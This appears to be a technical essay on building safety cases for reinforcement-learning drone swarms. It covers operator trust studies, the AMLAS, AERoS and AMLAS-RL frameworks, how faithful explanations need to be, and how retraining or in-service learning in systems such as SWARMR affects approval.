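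To test whether explanations help operators calibrate their trust, researchers should vary the swarm's reliability during the study, for example by jamming its radio, and check whether operators rely on it less when it performs worse and more when it recovers. One group should work without explanations, and another should sometimes get explanations that are plausible but wrong. The participants should be trained operators with a realistic number of drones and other duties. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of 55 articles, found very little design guidance, so developers have little to draw on when designing for such conditions.

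The study is difficult when errors are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, operators would have to catch all of about 60 independent dangerous errors to show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 5%. A swarm that is wrong once in ten decisions would produce 60 errors in about 600 decisions, but one that is wrong once in 1,000 would take about 60,000. Researchers can plant errors to save time, but frequent errors may keep participants more alert than they would be in service. Researchers could test this by giving some operators long, uneventful missions with one planted error each and comparing their miss rate with that of operators who see frequent errors.

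## Where explanation fits in a safety case

A safety case uses claims, evidence and arguments to explain why operator studies, flight tests, formal checks and the limits enforced in flight together justify a conclusion about safety. An authority can't approve a swarm based only on a study's finding that operators stop, say, 90% of its dangerous errors.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "two drones come within two metres of each other at most once in 100 hours". The evidence might be 300 hours of flight in which no two drones came that close. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the testers drew the missions at random from the conditions the swarm will meet in service. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are facts that would make the claim false or break its link to the evidence. For example, if the testers flew only in calm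 weather, the record of 300 hours would still be accurate, but the argument would fail.

### AMLAS, AERoS and reinforcement learning

AMLAS, guidance that the University of York published in 2021, describes how to build the part of a safety case that concerns a trained component. It assumes offline supervised learning from a fixed set of labelled examples. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted it to robot swarms and kept its six stages:

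1. Define the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards.
2. Turn the safety requirements into measurable ones.
3. Decide what data, test environments and measures to use.
4. Design the behaviour of the individual robots and test what the group does.
5. Verify the group's behaviour against the requirements.
6. Install it on the real robots and test again.

Each of the six stages produces an argument, and together these arguments form the safety case. If a check fails, the developers return to an earlier stage.

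Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote example requirements for the cloakroom robots. The swarm must have less than one collision at over 0.5 metres per second in a day of faultless operation. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, and a robot counts as stationary after 10 seconds without moving. The second requirement would detect deadlocks, which a collision count misses. Its strictness depends on swarm size, since one stationary robot outside the delivery area breaks the limit in a swarm of five, while a swarm of 50 may have four.

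Another requirement would be almost impossible to test. It limits the rise in high-impact collisions to less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication, but even a count of a million collisions varies by about 0.1% by chance.

AERoS treats emergent behaviour, rather than learning, as the source of difficulty, and developers may write the robots' rules by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using AMLAS for robots that learn. But AMLAS depends on labelled examples, so the two together don't cover a swarm trained by reinforcement learning.

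*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) supplies part of what is missing with AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS that replaces the data sets with plans for training, testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they work. The requirements cover whole sequences of actions because a single action is seldom safe or unsafe by itself.

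They tried the process on a simulated wheeled vehicle. It passed the developers' own 1,000 trials, but the verification team also started some trials close to an obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
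| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should revise their plans. The random trials were weaker evidence than they appeared. In the developers' own tests, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. Some missions could also have taken well over 20 steps, even though the average was 15.5.

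The formulas printed in the paper swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the researchers checked what they meant to check, but a reviewer who looked only at whether the software had reported a pass would not have noticed the error.

AMLAS-RL covers one vehicle. A swarm developer would have to combine it with AERoS and specify in the training plan which teammates each drone learns with, since the teammates' policies also change during training.

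### Hazards and targets for a search swarm

In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) identified hazards and designed a safety architecture for a search-and-rescue swarm. The design exists only on paper, with no hardware or flight tests. They require that a single drone crash uncontrolled less than once in 10 million flight hours, and that several drones collide less than once in a billion. They classify failing to detect the missing person as a minor failure and limit it to once in 1,000 hours.

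A separate monitor on each drone watches for faults. If the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor's own hardware fails unnoticed once in 100 million, the share of faults *C* that the monitor must catch follows from

$$10^{-4}(1-C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C > 0.9991$$

The monitor must therefore miss fewer than one in 1,100 flight-computer faults. This crash target is far stricter than SORA's. The British guidance calls for 30,000 test hours at the same SORA level, which corresponds to one loss of control in about 10,000 hours.

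The calculation covers equipment faults, not bad decisions by the policy. The monitor enforces one contract on the motors and battery, one on satellite positioning and one on the radio. None limits the distance between drones, so two drones with no faults could steer into each other without breaking a contract. Giacomossi and colleagues write that the monitor validates each drone's planned path, but they do not define a separation rule for it to apply. Their collision analysis gives no probabilities.

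### A worked fragment

Suppose the fire service makes this top claim: "Six drones of one type, running version 12 of the policy, are acceptably safe for searching uninhabited hillsides, in winds of up to 8 metres per second and with message delays of up to 0.2 seconds." Five subclaims could support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: the drones stay inside the permitted area | A conventionally written boundary program, traced to its requirements, and a braking calculation | False GPS positions, or weaker brakes than the calculation assumes |
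| Separation: two drones come within two metres at most once in 100 swarm hours | 300 swarm hours of randomly chosen missions without a close pass, and a failed search for counterexamples | An arrangement in which no drone can brake without approaching another, and which the missions never produced |
| Faults: a failure in one drone does not endanger the rest | Simulated and real tests with one drone failing, several failing, and all switching to their fallbacks at once | A kind of fault that nobody tried, or a flaw in the shared policy |
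| Operator: the operator ends the mission in time when the monitor can't help | A trial with trained crews and planted errors | Crews that miss more errors when errors are rare |
| Coverage: the tests represent all the declared conditions | Tests at the limits of wind and delay, and a measured gap between simulator and reality | Something that affects the policy and that nobody varied, such as a low sun |

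The argument also has to show that the five subclaims are enough. A reviewer could point out, for example, that none of them covers the hazard of the drones' rotors blowing loose rock onto the hiker.

An approval based on this table could go ahead without any explanation of the network. Explanations could still strengthen it in four ways, each requiring a different degree of fidelity.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

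**Finding hazards** requires the least fidelity from an explanation. A surrogate tree might show drones turning late when a neighbour approaches from below. Testers check this by simulating the real network, and lose only one simulation if the tree was wrong. If one such lead in 20 is right and each takes ten minutes to check, they find a fault about every three hours. The safety case cites the simulated failure and its repair, so it does not depend on the tree. However, finding no faults in the tree does not prove that the network has none.

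**Extending test results** to untested conditions requires the most evidence that an explanation is correct. Suppose the service wants to fly in winds of 10 metres per second. The developer explains that a drone always turns away when the gap to a neighbour and their closing speed reach certain values, whatever the wind. If that is true, engineers only have to calculate whether the drone can complete the turn at 10 metres per second. A fidelity score measured in winds of 8 metres per second does not establish that the drone follows the same rule at 10.

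The explanation can be wrong about some decisions, as long as the network never turns later than the explanation predicts. If the testers simulate about 3,000 independent encounters at the higher wind speed and see no late turns, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of late turns in such encounters at no more than about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This still requires running the network in the new conditions, but in short encounters between two drones instead of whole missions with six. The shorter tests are enough only if other drones nearby don't change the network's response, which the testers must also check.

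Explanations meant to **support operators** must be faithful when the swarm is wrong. If the swarm makes 5 bad decisions in 100 and 97% of the explanations are faithful, the three unfaithful ones could all accompany bad decisions and mislead the operator in 60% of the cases that call for action. If the safety case relies on the operator to stop 90% of the errors, and the operator has no other way to notice them, the explanations must reveal at least 90% of them.

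**Investigating accidents** needs complete fidelity, but only for one event. An investigator can feed the recorded observations into the same version of the policy, on the same type of computer, and check that it produces the recorded actions. If the actions differ, the record or the version is wrong. Once they match, the investigator can change one thing at a time in a simulator, such as correcting a false position that drone 4 sent, and see whether drone 5 still hits the obstacle.

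An accident investigation depends on what the drones recorded. Each drone needs to log its observations, the messages it sent and received, its actions, any random numbers used to choose them and every intervention by the monitor, all on synchronised clocks. Investigators need the logs of the whole swarm, including drones that landed undamaged. A drone that makes ten decisions a second, each from 100 four-byte numbers, records only about 14 megabytes of these numbers an hour, although camera images would add far more. If a crash destroys one drone's log, the messages that other drones received from it can partly replace the log. Investigators can use these records to find out why the accident happened, but not to estimate how often it would happen again.

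### An air traffic control agent for comparison

The top claim in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study from the Alan Turing Institute, is that a trained agent's behaviour is explainable "to the degree necessary" for controllers, engineers and regulators. The agent exists in simulation, but the case study concerns a hypothetical trial in which it recommends turns and changes of altitude to a controller at the London Area Control Centre.

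The study suggests four lines of argument:

- how the parts of the reward shaped the agent's priorities
- whether explanations help controllers without overloading them
- whether monitoring reveals when the agent leaves the conditions it can handle
- whether somebody has the records and the authority to stop the trial.

The last two would be just as useful for a policy that nobody could explain. The agent's policy network is opaque even though it has only about 8,320 parameters, so choosing a small network does not by itself solve the problem.

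One proposal is to show the controller the critic's estimate of future reward as a sign of confidence. A sudden drop might give early warning. But a low estimate means only that the predicted reward is low, and according to the study, researchers would have to test how the estimate relates to safety.

The air traffic controller approves each recommendation before any pilot acts on it, so an explanation can influence every decision. The fire service's drones together make dozens of decisions a second without waiting for human approval. During a mission, explanations can therefore support only the operator subclaim, which is a reason not to copy the structure of the air traffic safety case for a swarm.

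### Is explanation needed for approval?

The Turing case study raises but does not answer the question of whether an agent that performs well should count as safe if its developers cannot fully explain its recommendations.

The strongest argument that explanation is necessary concerns the coverage subclaim. Testers can vary only the conditions they think of, and without an explanation of the network they have to guess which ones matter. If they guess wrong, the evidence for the separation and fault subclaims loses its value too.

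The fire service can avoid this problem by declaring only conditions that it has tested. At a target of one failure in 100 hours, the 300 failure-free hours of testing needed are feasible. This would not work for a swarm over a stadium, where testing can't show that the swarm meets its target and only knowledge of the mechanism could provide the missing evidence. But no explanation method tested so far has shown enough fidelity to do this. Requiring explanation there means refusing approval for now, which may well be the right decision.

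The opposite view is that evidence of behaviour is enough. Authorities license pilots and controllers without knowing how their brains work, by testing them and limiting what they may do. The Turing study describes a similar assessment for software, called Machine Basic Training, in which certified assessors grade the software by the standards for human trainees. A faulty explanation could do harm if it persuaded an inspector to accept fewer tests.

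The comparison with people supports this view less than it seems to. According to the *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* study, human controllers have to explain their decisions during assessment as well as demonstrate them. Examiners also have long experience of how people fail, and six pilots make decisions separately, whereas six vehicles in a swarm can share the same learned policy. Still, most of the evidence in the table is about behaviour. For a low-risk swarm, this view is close to right, provided that testers use any available clues, including imperfect explanations, to decide what to test.

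The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using readable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched a network completely would be an equivalent model and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also argued that readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as distances and speeds rather than camera pixels.

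How much performance a decision tree loses compared with a network depends on the task. Chen, Milani and colleagues' small trees matched networks at controlling traffic lights but did worse when agents had to spread out without colliding, which is closer to a search. Ringer and Tokic's tree with 1,024 end points kept most of a network's reward, but few people could read it. Slower searching is itself a safety risk if the hiker is injured.

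In the fragment, a readable policy would make the coverage subclaim much easier to support, because engineers could read the actual rules that control the drones. Most of the defeaters would remain. False GPS positions made drones crash under hand-written rules, and three drones in a row can run out of room to brake whatever controls them. The sensible course is to train a readable policy first, measure how much worse it searches than a network, and use a network only where the difference matters. A network could still recognise people in the camera images while readable rules keep the drones apart.

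### What a change invalidates

A safety case applies to one version of a system. Suppose the fire service installs version 13 of the policy, or adds a heavier drone that carries first-aid kits:

| Subclaim | After retraining | After adding a drone type |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Evidence stands if it never relied on the policy | Recalculate the braking distance |
| Separation | Start the 300 hours again | Start again, with every pairing of types |
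| Faults | Repeat the tests | Repeat them and add the new type's faults |
| Operator | Repeat if the errors or explanations look different | Repeat with the mixed swarm |
| Coverage | Recheck which conditions affect the policy | Declare the permitted mixtures and test their limits |

Adding heavy drones to a swarm of light ones increases the kinds of pair from one to three: light with light, light with heavy, and heavy with heavy. The light drones need retesting even if their software is unchanged, because a heavy neighbour that brakes slowly gives them observations they have not had before.

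Comparing explanations before and after retraining could help testers decide what to test first. If the decision tree explaining the old network has drones turn at four metres and the tree for the new network has them turn at three, testers should start with close encounters. But identical trees would not show that the networks are identical, since both trees may leave out the part that changed.

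Comparing the networks directly is safer. Suppose an encounter between two drones lasts two seconds and involves 40 decisions, each from a fixed list of actions. If both versions choose the same actions, the encounter ends the same way. To keep the added risk per encounter to at most 0.1 percentage points, testers can allow the versions to disagree on no more than one decision in 40,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 120,000 independent decisions without a disagreement, which a simulator can supply.

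A new version that passed this test everywhere would behave like the old one, so there would be little reason to install it. The method is useful when a change affects only some conditions. If version 13 behaves differently only in winds above 6 metres per second, the close-encounter evidence from calmer flights can carry over, and the testers can concentrate on stronger winds. An explanation could suggest where the behaviour changes, and the testers could use the comparison to check it. A developer could find out how well this works by making known changes to a policy and checking whether the explanations reveal them.

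### SWARMR and continued updates

Makers of military swarms present frequent change as an advantage. In May 2026 Patria announced a partnership with the Finnish company NestAI, whose founder said European defence needs AI "designed to evolve after deployment". The statement describes NestAI's technology as AI that "continuously learns from operational data". It came out before SWARMR and does not mention it.

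Nexithon Technologies' commentary *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026) gives more detail about the system that Patria and NestAI showed on 2 December. One operator directs Scout reconnaissance drones and armed Striker drones, all running NestAI's operating system, and a person approves every attack. The drones keep coordinating if they lose the link to the ground. Buyers can choose the mix for each mission, so a swarm of six with both types has five possible compositions, and the safety case needs evidence for each.

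Human approval of attacks does not settle who approves a new way of coordinating. Patria does not say in its statement whether the coordination is learned at all, or what "evolve" means. Developers could release tested versions between missions, which fits the procedure above, or the drones could learn in service, in which case the version in flight may no longer be the one tested. Business Finland, the government's funding agency, calls the technology "safe, transparent and adaptable" in *NestAI’s develops physical AI for unmanned systems*, but a system can be transparent to a programmer without being transparent to an operator or an authority.

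Other armed forces also want swarms that keep changing. A Norwegian Army representative told Janes that the development of Valkyrie, the army's swarm software, "will hopefully never end". Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries increasingly consider learning from the battlefield in real time.

If every update required the fragment's 300 new swarm hours without a close pass, monthly updates would take 3,600 hours a year, or about ten hours of flying a day. According to Nexithon Technologies, NestAI argues that an enemy can learn to counter a system within weeks. Updates every two weeks would require 21 hours of flying a day, and a single close pass would add to that. A defence ministry may accept more risk in war than a fire service does in peacetime, but it would still have to decide who may approve an update and which tests that person can't skip.
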